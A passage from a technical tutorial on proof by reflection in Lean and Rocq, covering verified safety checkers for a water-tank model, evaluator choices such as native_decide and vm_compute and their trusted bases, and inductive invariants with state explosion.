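  | n + 1, s => p s && (next s).all fun t => within next p n t

def check (next : σ → List σ) : Form σ → σ → Bool
  | .atom p,     s => p s
  | .not f,      s => !check next f s
  | .and f g,    s => check next f s && check next g s
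  | .allNext f,  s => (next s).all fun t => check next f t
  | .always n f, s => within next (fun t => check next f t) n s
```

Only the last case differs much from the denotation. `Holds` quantifies over all states, whereas `within` tests the current state and then calls itself on each successor with one step fewer. A lemma about `within` closes this gap:

```
theorem within_iff (next : σ → List σ) (p : σ → Bool)
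    (n : Nat) (s : σ) :
    within next p n s = true ↔
      ∀ t, Reach next n s t → p t = true := by
  induction n generalizing s with
  | zero =>
    simp only [within]
    exact ⟨fun h t r => by cases r; exact h,
           fun h => h s .here⟩
  | succ n ih =>
    simp only [within, Bool.and_eq_true, List.all_eq_true, ih]
    constructor
    · intro ⟨hs, hn⟩ t r
      cases r with
      | here => exact hs
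      | step ht r => exact hn _ ht _ r
    · intro h
      exact ⟨h s .here, fun t ht u r => h u (.step ht r)⟩
```

The proof is by induction on n. With zero steps, the only reachable state is s. With n + 1 steps, a reachable state is either s, which `within` tests directly, or a state reachable within n steps from some successor of s, which the induction hypothesis covers.

The main theorem is then a short induction on formulas:

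```
theorem check_iff (next : σ → List σ) (f : Form σ) (s : σ) :
    check next f s = true ↔ Holds next f s := by
  induction f generalizing s with
  | atom p => simp [check, Holds]
  | not f ih => simp [check, Holds, ← ih]
  | and f g ihf ihg => simp [check, Holds, ihf, ihg]
  | allNext f ih => simp [check, Holds, ih]
  | always n f ih => simp [check, Holds, within_iff, ih]
```

For an atom, both sides are the same test. For `and`, the induction hypotheses replace each Boolean part with the proposition it decides. For `allNext`, a library lemma turns the check over a list into a statement about its members. These members are different states from `s`, so the induction hypothesis must hold for every state, and `generalizing s` ensures this. The `always` case applies `within_iff` and then the induction hypothesis.

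The theorem supplies the missing `Decidable` instance, and `decide` can use it for the tank:

```
instance (next : σ → List σ) (f : Form σ) (s : σ) :
    Decidable (Holds next f s) :=
  decidable_of_iff (check next f s = true) (check_iff next f s)

def tankNext : Nat × Bool → List (Nat × Bool) := fun (l, p) =>
  [0, 1, 2].map fun d => (newLevel l p d, decide (l ≤ 5))

def ok : Form (Nat × Bool) :=
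  .atom fun s => decide (0 < s.1 ∧ s.1 < 12)

example : Holds tankNext (.always 8 ok) (6, false) := by
  decide +kernel
```

### Soundness alone or completeness as well

`check_iff` proves soundness and completeness together. Negation makes this necessary, as with the evenness checker on trees, because the soundness of `not f` depends on the completeness of `f`.

A designer who needs only soundness can restrict `not` to atoms. Soundness can then be proved by induction without also proving the converse, and `next` no longer has to be exact. It may over-approximate by returning successors that the real system does not have. `always n ok` remains sound because the checker only tests extra states. With unrestricted negation, an extra bad successor could make the checker return true for `not (allNext ok)` even though every real next state satisfies `ok`.

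Soundness is enough when the user will respond to "false" by trying another method. Completeness is worth proving if someone will act on "false", for example by concluding that a controller is faulty. A `Decidable` instance also requires completeness.

### Termination and data structures

Both functions in the example terminate by structural recursion, `check` on the formula and `within` on the number of steps. Many procedures are not structurally recursive. Ringer and colleagues describe a verified program that decides whether a string matches a regular expression. One step regroups (a·b)·c as a·(b·c), which is no smaller, so the program uses well-founded recursion. In Lean, a step limit is often the better choice. A checker that only has to be sound can return false when it reaches the limit, so only a complete checker needs a proof that the limit is high enough.

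The choice of data structure can matter more than anything else. `within` explores a tree of demand sequences and tests a state again each time a different sequence leads to it. For 8 steps of the tank this means 9,841 tests, but for 25 steps it means about 1.3 trillion. The remedy is to advance a whole list of states at once and remove duplicates after each step:

```
def layers [DecidableEq σ] (next : σ → List σ) (p : σ → Bool) :
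    Nat → List σ → Bool
  | 0,     ss => ss.all p
  | n + 1, ss => ss.all p &&
      layers next p n (ss.flatMap next).eraseDups
```

Every list after the first has at most 26 states, so 25 steps take at most 676 tests. The new lemma covers every state in the list instead of a single state, and its proof also uses the fact that `eraseDups` keeps the same members. The denotation does not change, and `check_iff` changes only where it cites the lemma.

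Malecha and colleagues measured the effects of two smaller design choices in Coq. They first used an equality test that returned a proof along with its answer, so Coq had to evaluate the proofs too. Switching to a plain Boolean test with a separate theorem cut the time for generating and checking proofs by 40 percent. They also compared two data types for expressions. One could represent only well-typed expressions, while the other allowed ill-typed ones and had a denotation function that returned no value for them. The looser type was faster to compute with, but its theorems needed extra hypotheses.

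### Reification

The tank example needs no reification because its formula is already written as data. By the conversion rule, the result also proves the plain statement that `Holds` unfolds to, which does not mention `Form`. A general-purpose tactic starts with a plain statement and has to translate it into data.

Sakaguchi (2022), in *Reflexive tactics for algebra, revisited*, works through an equation between integers:

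(x + (−y)) + x = (−y) + (x + x)

The data type has constructors for numbered variables, zero, negation and addition. The tactic walks through the goal, replaces each operation with its constructor, and gives each new variable the next free number. Here x becomes X₀ and y becomes X₁, and the tactic records the list [x, y] so that the denotation function can put the variables back. It produces these trees:

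Add (Add X₀ (Opp X₁)) X₀

Add (Opp X₁) (Add X₀ X₀)

The checker computes the coefficients of the difference between the trees. Each side simplifies to 2x − y, so every coefficient of the difference is zero and the checker returns true.

A mistake in the tactic cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem, because the kernel compares the denotation of the trees with the original goal. If the tactic swapped x and y in one tree, the denotation would not match the goal and the kernel would reject the proof. If the tactic mistook a sum for an unknown variable, the checker might return false.

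Coq's older algebra tactics often failed this way on goals from Mathematical Components, where two plus signs can look identical but refer to addition through different chains of definitions. The tactics compared the underlying terms syntactically, so they treated the two as different operations. Sakaguchi's version matches the operation's name syntactically but compares the arguments by reduction.

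Reification can also take longer than the proof itself. In an early version of Malecha and colleagues' system, written in Coq's tactic language, it took almost half of the total time, partly because Coq rechecked the type of every intermediate expression. After they rewrote it as a plugin in OCaml, the language Coq is written in, the time for ten examples fell from about 32 minutes to 22 seconds.

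### Four procedures in use

**Commutative rings and fields.** Coq's `ring` tactic proves equations that follow from the laws of addition and multiplication by reducing both sides to a polynomial normal form. `field` adds division and leaves the user to prove that the denominators are not zero. For (n² − 1)/(n − 1) = n + 1, the user must prove n − 1 ≠ 0. Sakaguchi adapted both tactics to Mathematical Components and tried them on a formal proof that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, is irrational. The new `field` tactic took 27 seconds to prove one equation there, which was represented as a tree of 113,657 constructors. Checking the whole proof took 6 minutes 52 seconds, down from 9 minutes 19 seconds. The older version already used reflection, so the speedup came from better engineering.

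Sakaguchi contrasts reflection with `ring_exp`, a Lean tactic that produces a proof of each rewriting step. People considered that approach faster than reflection in Lean, but Sakaguchi expected it not to scale to very large equations. The algebra solvers in `grind`, a newer general-purpose Lean tactic, do use reflection.

Malecha and colleagues' MirrorShard library proves statements about programs with pointers in separation logic, where P * Q means that memory divides into two separate parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. A typical goal is to prove that three cells, each pointing to the next, form a linked list. No fixed procedure could cover every data structure a programmer might invent, so the checker accepts lemmas that the user has proved as ordinary theorems, each supplied with its proof. The checker's soundness theorem covers any such lemmas, so a new data structure doesn't require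 a new soundness proof.

In a test on linked lists, the earlier proof-producing tactics timed out at a length of 32, while MirrorShard finished in under a second. On complete programs, verification time stayed about the same, because the new system had more to prove, such as that programs never access invalid memory, and two-thirds of the time still went to ordinary tactics. Descriptions of memory in well-structured programs also tend to be short, so there is less time to save.

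**Presburger arithmetic.** This is the theory of the integers with addition, comparison and divisibility by constants, but no multiplication of variables. It allows any combination of "for all" and "there exists". Chaieb and Nipkow, in *Verifying and reflecting quantifier elimination for Presburger arithmetic*, verified Cooper's algorithm for it in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. The algorithm removes quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. After some rearrangement, it uses this equivalence:

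∃x P(x) ⟺ P₋∞(j) for some j in {1, …, δ}, or P(b + j) for some b in B and j in {1, …, δ}

Here B contains the lower bounds that P places on x, and δ is the least common multiple of the divisors in P. P₋∞ is what P becomes when x is a very large negative number. The equivalence holds because if x satisfies P and is not within δ of a lower bound, then x − δ also satisfies P. Subtracting δ repeatedly therefore either reaches a value just above a lower bound or continues forever.

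One example is the claim that some multiple x of 4 lies strictly between 4 and 8. The only lower bound is 4, δ is 4, and P₋∞ is false because a very negative x is not above 4. That leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 to try, and all four fail, so the claim is false.

The formalisation took about 5,000 lines. On 64 theorems, the verified procedure took 3.48 seconds, compared with 3.91 for an unverified program and 703 for a version that produced a full proof each time. However, Isabelle ran the verified procedure as compiled code and accepted the answer, so Isabelle's code generator became part of the trusted base. In *Proof Synthesis and Reflection for Linear Arithmetic*, Chaieb and Nipkow later found reflection 133 times faster for integers and 63 times faster for a similar procedure on linear formulas about real numbers.

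*Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types*, by Li, Foo and colleagues (2026), presents a type checker for a small programming language. They proved in Lean that every program the checker accepts has a derivation in their typing rules, and that programs with such derivations never abort with a type error. The rules can describe how a memory cell's type changes as a program runs, or the size and balance of a data structure.

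The checker is deliberately incomplete. For example, it accepts one function type in place of another only if the two are identical, although the rules also allow some that differ. It therefore rejects some correct programs, but it needs no external solver. Checking most programs with concrete types takes about a tenth of a second or less in compiled code, and checking those that must work for every type takes one to three seconds without compiled code.

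Their hardest example is insertion into a red-black tree, a kind of balanced search tree. The checker takes about 15 minutes to prove by reflection that the result is still balanced, for trees of every height. Lean checks a handwritten proof of the same fact in 15 seconds, but that proof is 5,090 lines long.

### When the proof is worth writing

Harrison's doubt about whether reflection is worth the effort applies to these procedures too, because a tactic that produces a proof for each goal needs no soundness theorem. Verifying a procedure certainly takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues' checker has about 20,600 lines, plus 14,700 for the arithmetic it relies on. That is as long as seven hand proofs of red-black insertion. Chaieb and Nipkow note that reflection may also require users to formalise notions that existing tactics handle, such as sorting the terms of a sum.

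Saved machine time alone rarely justifies writing a decision procedure and proving it correct. The Presburger procedure saved about 11 seconds per theorem. If each of its 5,000 lines took only a minute to write, it would have to run about 27,000 times to save as much time as it took to write. A widely used tactic may run that often, since every rebuild of a library runs its proofs again, but a procedure for a single project probably won't.

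The case for reflection is stronger when separate proofs are too large to produce at all. Proofs in Presburger arithmetic can grow faster than exponentially with the size of the formula, while a reflective proof stays short. Emitting proofs also makes bugs harder to find. A tactic may prove 0 < x + 0 where its next step expects 0 < x, and this bug can go unnoticed until a user's goal triggers it. Until they completed the soundness proofs, Malecha and colleagues kept finding errors in how their procedures numbered variables, including some that their tests had missed.

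*Building Decision Procedures in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* (Blanqui, Jouannaud and Strub, 2007) instead proposes letting the conversion rule call decision procedures. Lists of length n + 1 and 1 + n would then have the same type without any proof by the user. Each procedure would return a certificate, and the kernel would include the program that checks it. This avoids a soundness proof inside the logic, but every new theory enlarges the trusted base.

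Emitting proofs usually takes less work than verifying a procedure when there are only a few small goals or the class of problems is still changing. A verified procedure is worth writing when the class is stable and the goals are numerous or very large. This is often true of safety checks on finite models, because one procedure serves every model and a single run may visit millions of states. The soundness proof can also be short, as it is for the formula language above. If finding an answer is much harder than checking it, it is better to leave the search unverified and prove only a certificate checker correct.

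## Choosing how the checker is run: kernel, virtual machine or compiled code

A soundness theorem describes the checker as the logic defines it. To use the theorem, a user has to run the checker with an evaluator that follows that definition and get `true`. Rocq and Lean each offer several evaluators. The faster ones usually depend on more code that could contain mistakes, so the choice affects both how large a model the checker can handle and how far a user can trust the result.

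### Reduction in the kernel

Ordinary kernel reduction works directly on expressions and is good at comparing two of them without fully evaluating either. Melquiond (2026), in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*, gives the example of 15! and 15 × 14!. In unary notation either result would have over a trillion successors, so Rocq cannot compute it. But if Rocq unfolds the first factorial once, it can match the two expressions part by part. This shortcut does not help with `check input = true`, where the kernel has to run the whole checker.

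The choice of data types greatly affects speed. Lean's kernel passes arithmetic on the built-in natural numbers to GMP, a library for large integers. In *Trusting native_decide*, a thread started by Voss (2025), Mario Carneiro warns that a user's own copy of the type, with the same definition, would be extremely slow because the kernel would compute in unary. Rocq has built-in 63-bit integers, floating-point numbers and arrays. Reading or changing the latest version of an array takes constant time, which suits a checker that must record the states it has visited. All these fast operations are part of the trusted base.

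### Bytecode and machine code in Rocq

Running the checker as compiled code is much faster than evaluating it by rewriting expressions, but a kernel also has to evaluate expressions with unknown variables and compare functions. Code from an ordinary compiler cannot do either, because it needs a value for every variable and can run a function but cannot inspect its definition.

Benjamin Grégoire and Xavier Leroy solved this problem in 2002 with an abstract machine, a simple simulated computer, adapted from the one that runs OCaml bytecode. The machine represents an unknown variable by a special value that collects any arguments it receives. To examine a function, the machine applies it to a new unknown. For example, applying the function that maps x to 0 + x to an unknown y gives y, so the function returns its argument unchanged. Rocq's `vm_compute` runs on this machine. Grégoire proved the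 design correct in Coq, but the proof does not cover the C and OCaml code that implements it.

Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire (2011), in *Full reduction at full throttle*, went a step further and translated Coq's expressions into ordinary OCaml programs, which the standard OCaml compiler turns into machine code. Their work led to `native_compute`. They timed the same tasks with each evaluator on a 64-bit computer:

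| Task | Standard reduction | Bytecode | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a pigeonhole formula is always true | 4 min 53 s | 22.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Test whether a number of the form 2ᵖ − 1 is prime | 10 min 10 s | 29.8 s | 8.5 s |
| Show that a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube is always solvable in 11 moves | Out of memory | 15.6 s | 4.5 s |
| Run Cooper's algorithm on a formula with five variables | Not tested | 48.2 s | 9.4 s |
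| Check the configurations in the four colour theorem | Not tested | 3 h 7 min | 34 min 47 s |
| Make 2²⁷ trivial recursive calls | 2 min 27 s | 14.3 s | 1.05 s |

On the tasks that all three evaluators finished, bytecode was 10 to 20 times faster than standard reduction. Machine code was usually two to five times faster than bytecode, and about 14 times faster on the recursive calls, which allocate no memory. Standard reduction could not complete the Rubik's cube task, which is the most like a safety check because it covers every state of a finite system.

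A user selects an evaluator by attaching a type to a proof with a special symbol, `<:` for bytecode or `<<:` for machine code. For the evenness checker, the bytecode version is:

```
Theorem even_2000_vm : even 2000.
Proof.
exact (evenb_sound 2000
         (eq_refl true <: evenb 2000 = true)).
Qed.
```

The tactic `vm_compute` evaluates the goal while the user is writing the proof, and the kernel then evaluates it again at `Qed`. With `vm_cast_no_check`, only the second evaluation takes place.

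Machine code also takes longer to prepare. According to Melquiond, Rocq compiles each definition to bytecode as soon as the user makes it. It produces machine code at the end of the file, or when the user calls `native_compute` if it hasn't done so already. For a run of a few seconds, this preparation can cancel out the gain in speed.

Both evaluators enlarge the trusted base, but neither adds an axiom to the theorem, because the kernel calls them itself. Boespflug and colleagues acknowledge that `native_compute` requires trust in the whole OCaml compiler, but argue that Coq's users already trust it, since Coq is written in OCaml. This argument is only partly convincing, because everyone who uses Coq runs the same compiled kernel, whereas `native_compute` compiles new code for each checker, which might trigger an undiscovered compiler bug. The translation into OCaml also uses operations that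 bypass OCaml's type checks. Developers have found critical bugs in both `vm_compute` and `native_compute`.

### Evaluation that produces a proof in Lean

Lean's kernel has no counterpart to `vm_compute`. In February 2026, Lean's developers instead added an evaluator that works outside the kernel and produces a proof of its answer. *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly* (Różowski, 2026) presents `cbv`, which evaluates expressions, and `decide_cbv`, which uses `cbv` to evaluate a `Decidable` instance. `cbv` stands for "call by value", which means evaluating a function's arguments before the function itself.

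Różowski's first example is a function, `nofib`, that computes each Fibonacci number by calling itself on the two preceding positions. Plain reflexivity proves that `nofib 10` is 55, but it fails on a claim about position 200, which `cbv` proves:

```
example : nofib 200 % 3 = 0 := by cbv
```

Following the definition call by call would take about 9 × 10⁴¹ calls, so `cbv` can succeed only by reusing results it has already computed.

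The second example came from Alastair Irving, another forum user, who found that `decide` could not prove that 15 is not a prime power (a prime multiplied by itself some number of times, or a prime on its own). It worked for smaller numbers and for larger even ones. Mathlib looks for the smallest prime factor by testing 2 and then searching the odd numbers with well-founded recursion, on which `decide` gets stuck. Since 15 is the smallest odd number above 1 that is not a prime power, it is the first to cause trouble. `decide_cbv` proves the claim:

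```
example : ¬ IsPrimePow 15 := by decide_cbv
```

Różowski also used `decide_cbv` on a far larger number ending in 5. This example is weak evidence of speed, because the search for the smallest factor stops at 5.

These tactics need no extra axiom because every evaluation step has a proof. Lean can prove equations that describe a recursive function, such as `nofib (n + 2) = nofib (n + 1) + nofib n`. `cbv` replaces the left side of such an equation with the right side and keeps the proof that the two are equal. It then combines these proofs into a proof that the original expression equals the final value, which the kernel checks like any other proof. This also works for functions defined by well-founded recursion, because the equations hold however Lean built the function internally.

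Unlike a proof by reflection, the proof that `cbv` produces grows with the number of different steps, so `cbv` suits computations that are awkward for the kernel but not very long.

`cbv` stopped being experimental in May 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0* (2026). In that version, users can limit the number of steps, and `cbv` stops evaluating an "and" or an "or" once the first part determines the result. This can save time when a checker runs a quick test before a slow one. Users can also mark definitions that `cbv` should not unfold, an option added in *Lean 4.29.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026).

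### Native evaluation in Lean and its axioms

For longer computations, Lean offers *native evaluation*, which runs the checker as compiled machine code and accepts the answer without repeating the computation in the kernel. The tactic is `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`.

Until early 2026, this involved the kernel. Kyle Miller explains the steps in *Linter for native_decide*, a thread started by Rothgang (2025). To prove a proposition p, the tactic defined a Boolean constant equal to `decide p`. It then built a proof with `Lean.ofReduceBool`, a general principle that lets the kernel accept a value computed by compiled code. When the kernel reached this step, it called Lean's evaluator and accepted the result. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, every theorem proved this way up to Lean 4.28 listed the same general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`,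 among its assumptions.

Lean 4.29, released in March 2026, changed this. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Heads up*, the tactic now runs the computation itself and, if the answer is `true`, adds an axiom that asserts just that result. The kernel no longer calls compiled code. For the tank formula from the previous section, this looks as follows:

```
theorem tank_ok :
    Holds tankNext (.always 8 ok) (6, false) := by
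  native_decide

#print axioms tank_ok
```

The last command lists the axioms that the theorem depends on. They now include one with a name such as `tank_ok._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which asserts that `decide` returns `true` for this formula. A theorem that uses three native computations depends on three such axioms. Clicking an axiom's name in the editor leads to the tactic that added it. Lean 4.35 removed the old machinery.

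A native computation relies on the compiler and on any substitutes for the functions being run. Library authors can make Lean run a different function from the one the logic defines, usually because it is faster. The attribute `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, and `extern` substitutes code from another language, such as C. Neither requires a proof that the two functions agree. A third attribute, `csimp`, requires such a proof, but in May 2025 Carneiro complained that Lean did not track the axioms used in these proofs. Every substitution that the checker uses, directly or through a library, becomes part of the trusted base.

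Mathlib forbids `native_decide` for this reason. A wrong answer in Mathlib could affect every theorem that builds on it, and a reader could not tell from one general axiom which substitutions a proof had used. In May 2025 Michael Rothgang proposed an automatic warning against the tactic, because Mathlib's routine checks did not yet enforce the rule. Mathlib's daily check with nanoda, an independent kernel, also compares the axioms it finds with a list of permitted ones. Hanson (2026) noted in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* that this comparison would still catch a proof by `native_decide`, even though the list included one compiler axiom.

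An outside kernel cannot recheck a native computation because it does not have Lean's compiler. It can check the rest of the proof, but it has to accept the result of the computation without checking it. It could try to run the checker by reduction instead, but users normally choose native evaluation because reduction would be too slow.

### When compiled code and the logic disagree

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a mismatch between the logical definition of a function and its compiled code. The function extracts part of a string. If a program asks for one byte at a position extremely far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. One could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty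 and by native evaluation that it was not, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

Trail of Bits used the mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. That theorem is true, but the same method would have proved a false one. The kernel correctly derived the conclusion from a false axiom, so the error was not in the kernel. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers finished fixing it five days after the report.

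Lean's editor showed its usual check marks beside the theorem, but the axiom list contained a sign of the problem. Besides Lean's three standard axioms, it included `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. This name shows only that the proof used native evaluation, as correct proofs by `native_decide` also do, so a reader still has to check whether the computation behind the axiom was right.

*Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025) had reported a similar mismatch nine months earlier, in a function that combines the elements of an array up to a given end position. If that position was beyond the end of the array, the logical definition stopped at the last element, but the compiled version ignored the elements and returned the starting value.

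Both errors appeared only for positions outside the data, so an ordinary safety checker might never have triggered them. But someone trying to prove a false theorem would look for such cases, and they are getting easier to find. Trail of Bits found the string error while using the AI model GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Should native evaluation become trusted?

Lean's users and developers disagree about whether proofs by native evaluation should eventually count as fully as other proofs. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, a discussion GasStationManager (2025) started, Mirek Olšák argued that they should. The kernel will never match compiled code on long computations, and Olšák thinks the objections can be met in principle by proving the compiler correct and by making `native_decide` either record the unproved substitutions it uses or avoid them.

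Henrik Böving, who works on Lean's compiler, also defended native evaluation, which can run the same code several orders of magnitude faster. Some users check certificates of hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes, and a step-by-step record of such a check would be too large for the kernel as well. Böving nevertheless opposed proving Lean's compiler correct, because its developers would have to repair the proof whenever they changed the compiler, and preferred to build separate evaluation engines that users could trust.

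Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users had to trust more than the compiler. Any library could add substitutions, so the general axiom stood for an unlimited set of extensions and was useful only for confirming that a proof did not use it. Böving answered that this was too strong for `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers. The tactic uses only substitutions from Lean's core library, which people can review and are among its best-tested code. The tactic's computations can involve tables with hundreds of thousands of entries, far too many for the kernel. Carneiro replied that small cases could still run in the kernel, but Böving had rarely seen users with cases that small.

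The later mismatches weaken Böving's answer, since both the array function and the string function belong to Lean's core library. They show that errors on unusual inputs can remain despite review and heavy use, though not that `bv_decide` ever gave a wrong result.

Proving the compiler correct would also be expensive; Voss guessed it might take tens of millions of dollars of labour. In the same thread, Jason Rute proposed cheaper steps, such as a version of `native_decide` without known exploits, a trustworthy tactic for the most common computations, and a faster kernel whose improvements have been proved correct. Carneiro suggested allowing only approved substitutions. Lean would have to enforce this during compilation, because the stored files contain the compiled result but no record of how the compiler produced it.

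The question has become more pressing because several AI systems produce proofs that contain `native_decide`. GasStationManager built an AI agent that replaces each use with an ordinary proof. It succeeded on all the solutions tried, which came from two AI provers and involved mostly small computations. Kim Morrison wanted the owners of such systems to turn `native_decide` off by default. Morrison also hoped that new automation would soon handle small cases with proofs the kernel can check, and `decide_cbv` appeared two months later.

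The 2026 changes have settled part of the dispute. Small computations now seldom need native evaluation, and the new axioms show exactly which results from compiled code a theorem depends on. But the axioms do not list the substitutions behind those results, so Carneiro's main objection still applies to large computations.

### Choosing by size and cost of error

If kernel reduction can finish the check, there is little reason to use anything else, because the other evaluators that leave no proof require more trust. If it is too slow, it usually makes sense to improve the checker first. For example, removing duplicate states from the 25-step tank check saves far more time than any compiler could.

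In Rocq, `vm_compute` is a reasonable next step even for important results, since it gives most of the available speedup and its design has been proved correct. `native_compute` is worth the extra trust it requires mainly when `vm_compute` takes hours.

In Lean, `decide_cbv` suits short computations on which the kernel gets stuck. For long ones, the choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. A designer comparing draft controllers can use `native_decide`, because a wrong answer at that stage only wastes time, and then run the final version through the kernel. The kernel run may be impractical for a large model. If the kernel is a thousand times slower, a check that takes an hour in compiled code would take about six weeks.

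If an error could hurt people, the designer should first look for a certificate small enough for the kernel to check, or move the checker to Rocq and use `vm_compute`. If neither is possible, the designer can review the substitutions that the checker uses, then keep the native result and state its axiom as an assumption. Even with these precautions, a user should not accept native evaluation in a proof from someone who might want to deceive, or in an unreviewed AI-generated proof, which the Lean Language Reference puts in the same category.

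## Checking finite-state world models

The tank has only 26 states, so we can easily verify it by several methods and compare the work they require. Each method checks the same claim, that no sequence of demands, of any length, brings the level to 0 or 12.

### Three ways to verify the tank

The most direct method is to try every sequence of demands. There are 81 sequences of 4 steps and about 3.5 billion of 20 steps, but this method would settle the question only by trying all 850 billion sequences of 25 steps.

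A search that records the states it has visited needs far less work. It starts from level 6 with the pump off and computes the successors of each new state:

| Step | New levels, pump off | New levels, pump on | New states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | | 1 |
| 1 | 4, 5 | | 2 |
| 2 | | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | | 5 |
| 5 | | | 0 |

Step 5 adds no new states, so the search has found all 15 reachable states, and none is bad. With three demands per state, the search computes 45 successors. The 81 demand sequences of length 4 also pass through all 15 states, but a program that doesn't record the states it visits cannot determine that no others are reachable.

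The third method is to check an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that meets three conditions. *Lean as a Multi-Modal Meta Verifier* (Sergey, 2026) calls them initiation (the set contains every initial state), safety (it contains no bad state) and consecution (no step leaves it). The obvious candidate is the set of all 22 states that are not bad. It meets the first two conditions but fails consecution. At level 11 with the pump on, the tank fills whatever the demand, and at level 1 with the pump off, a demand of 1 or 2 empties it. No run reaches either state, but the check covers single steps from every state in the set, reachable or not.

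A state in the candidate set that can step outside the set is a *counterexample to induction*. Five of the 22 states are counterexamples: levels 1 and 2 with the pump off, and levels 9, 10 and 11 with it on. The other 17 states form an inductive invariant. In other models, removing counterexamples can create new ones, so the designer has to repeat the removal until none are left. If this removes an initial state, the model is unsafe.

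A slightly smaller set also works: the pump is off and the level is 4 to 11, or the pump is on and the level is 2 to 8. These are 15 states with 45 transitions, which fall into four groups:

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| Pump off, level 6 to 11 | Pump off, level 4 to 11 |
| Pump off, level 4 or 5 | Pump on, level 2 to 5 |
| Pump on, level 2 to 5 | Pump on, level 3 to 8 |
| Pump on, level 6 to 8 | Pump off, level 7 to 11 |

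Every next state is in the set, so the tank is safe. The set consists of exactly the reachable states. Every invariant must contain these states, so any invariant requires at least 45 checks.

For the tank, then, checking the smallest invariant takes as many transitions as the search. But with an invariant, the checker can test the states in any order and doesn't have to record which ones it has visited. An invariant can also be a short formula that covers a huge or infinite set of states. However, somebody has to find the invariant.

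### A checker for invariants

The following Lean checker takes the invariant as a list `J`:

```
variable {σ : Type}

inductive Run (next : σ → List σ) (init : List σ) : σ → Prop where
  | start {s} : s ∈ init → Run next init s
  | step {s t} : Run next init s → t ∈ next s → Run next init t

def invCheck [DecidableEq σ] (next : σ → List σ)
    (bad : σ → Bool) (init J : List σ) : Bool :=
  init.all (fun s => decide (s ∈ J)) &&
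  J.all fun s => !bad s && (next s).all fun t => decide (t ∈ J)

theorem invCheck_sound [DecidableEq σ] {next : σ → List σ}
    {bad : σ → Bool} {init J : List σ}
    (h : invCheck next bad init J = true) :
    ∀ s, Run next init s → bad s = false := by
  simp only [invCheck, Bool.and_eq_true, List.all_eq_true,
    decide_eq_true_eq, Bool.not_eq_true'] at h
  obtain ⟨h0, hJ⟩ := h
  have inJ : ∀ s, Run next init s → s ∈ J := by
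    intro s r
    induction r with
    | start hs => exact h0 _ hs
    | step _ ht ih => exact (hJ _ ih).2 _ ht
  exact fun s r => (hJ s (inJ s r)).1
```

`Run next init s` means that `s` is reachable from an initial state. The proof is the usual induction on the number of steps, using initiation for the base case and consecution for the inductive step.

With `tankNext` from the safety-formula example, the theorem about the tank is:

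```
def isBad (s : Nat × Bool) : Bool := s.1 == 0 || s.1 == 12

def tankInv : List (Nat × Bool) :=
  [4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11].map (fun l => (l, false)) ++
  [2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8].map (fun l => (l, true))

theorem tank_safe :
    ∀ s, Run tankNext [(6, false)] s → isBad s = false :=
  invCheck_sound (J := tankInv) (by decide +kernel)
```

Unlike the earlier formula about 8 steps, this theorem covers runs of every length. The invariant does not appear in its statement, so a reader can understand the theorem without looking at `tankInv`, and the list can come from any source, even an unverified search. A wrong list can only make the checker return false.

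The checker can return false even when the model is safe, so another list might still work. If the list contains exactly the reachable states, the checker returns false only if one of them is bad.

### State explosion

A model has a state for every combination of values of its variables, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The table counts states for several identical tanks that run side by side, each with its own demand:

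| Tanks | All states | Reachable states | Reachable, ignoring order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 676 | 225 | 120 |
| 5 | 11.9 million | 759,375 | 11,628 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.8 × 10¹¹ | 1,961,256 |

Each state of the ten-tank model also has 59,049 combinations of demands to try.

An *explicit-state* model checker is a program that visits states one by one. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of how researchers verify consensus protocols, reports that such tools usually handle only small configurations, often with at most ten processes. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) illustrates the practical limit with a model of a protocol that lets one computer at a time hold a lease. Running all the model's checks takes more than 40 hours on a four-core server with 64 GB of memory, mostly for searches through billions of states. The searches used TLC, the standard explicit-state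 checker for the specification language TLA+. TLC runs as compiled code, and a proof assistant's kernel would check far fewer states in the same time.

Symmetry can reduce the number of states. If the tanks are interchangeable, "tank 1 at level 4 and tank 2 at level 9" is safe exactly when the state with those levels swapped is safe, so a checker needs to visit only one of the two. The last column of the table gives the number of states counted this way, which for ten tanks is almost 300,000 times smaller than the number in the column before it. Another checker for TLA+, ty, offers this reduction and partial-order reduction, which avoids exploring different orders of steps that do not affect each other.

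A verified checker that uses symmetry needs a proof that swapping two tanks preserves the initial states, the bad states and the steps. The proof would fail if, for example, tank 1 had priority whenever water was short.

*Symbolic* model checkers use formulas to represent whole sets of states. Ten tanks need 50 bits, four for each level and one for each pump, and the invariant is the same short condition repeated ten times. The checker uses a solver to search for a state that satisfies the invariant but has a successor that does not. If the solver proves that none exists, consecution holds for all 577 billion states in the invariant, without the checker listing any of them. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) uses TLC to enumerate the states of TLA+ models and Apalache to reason about them symbolically.

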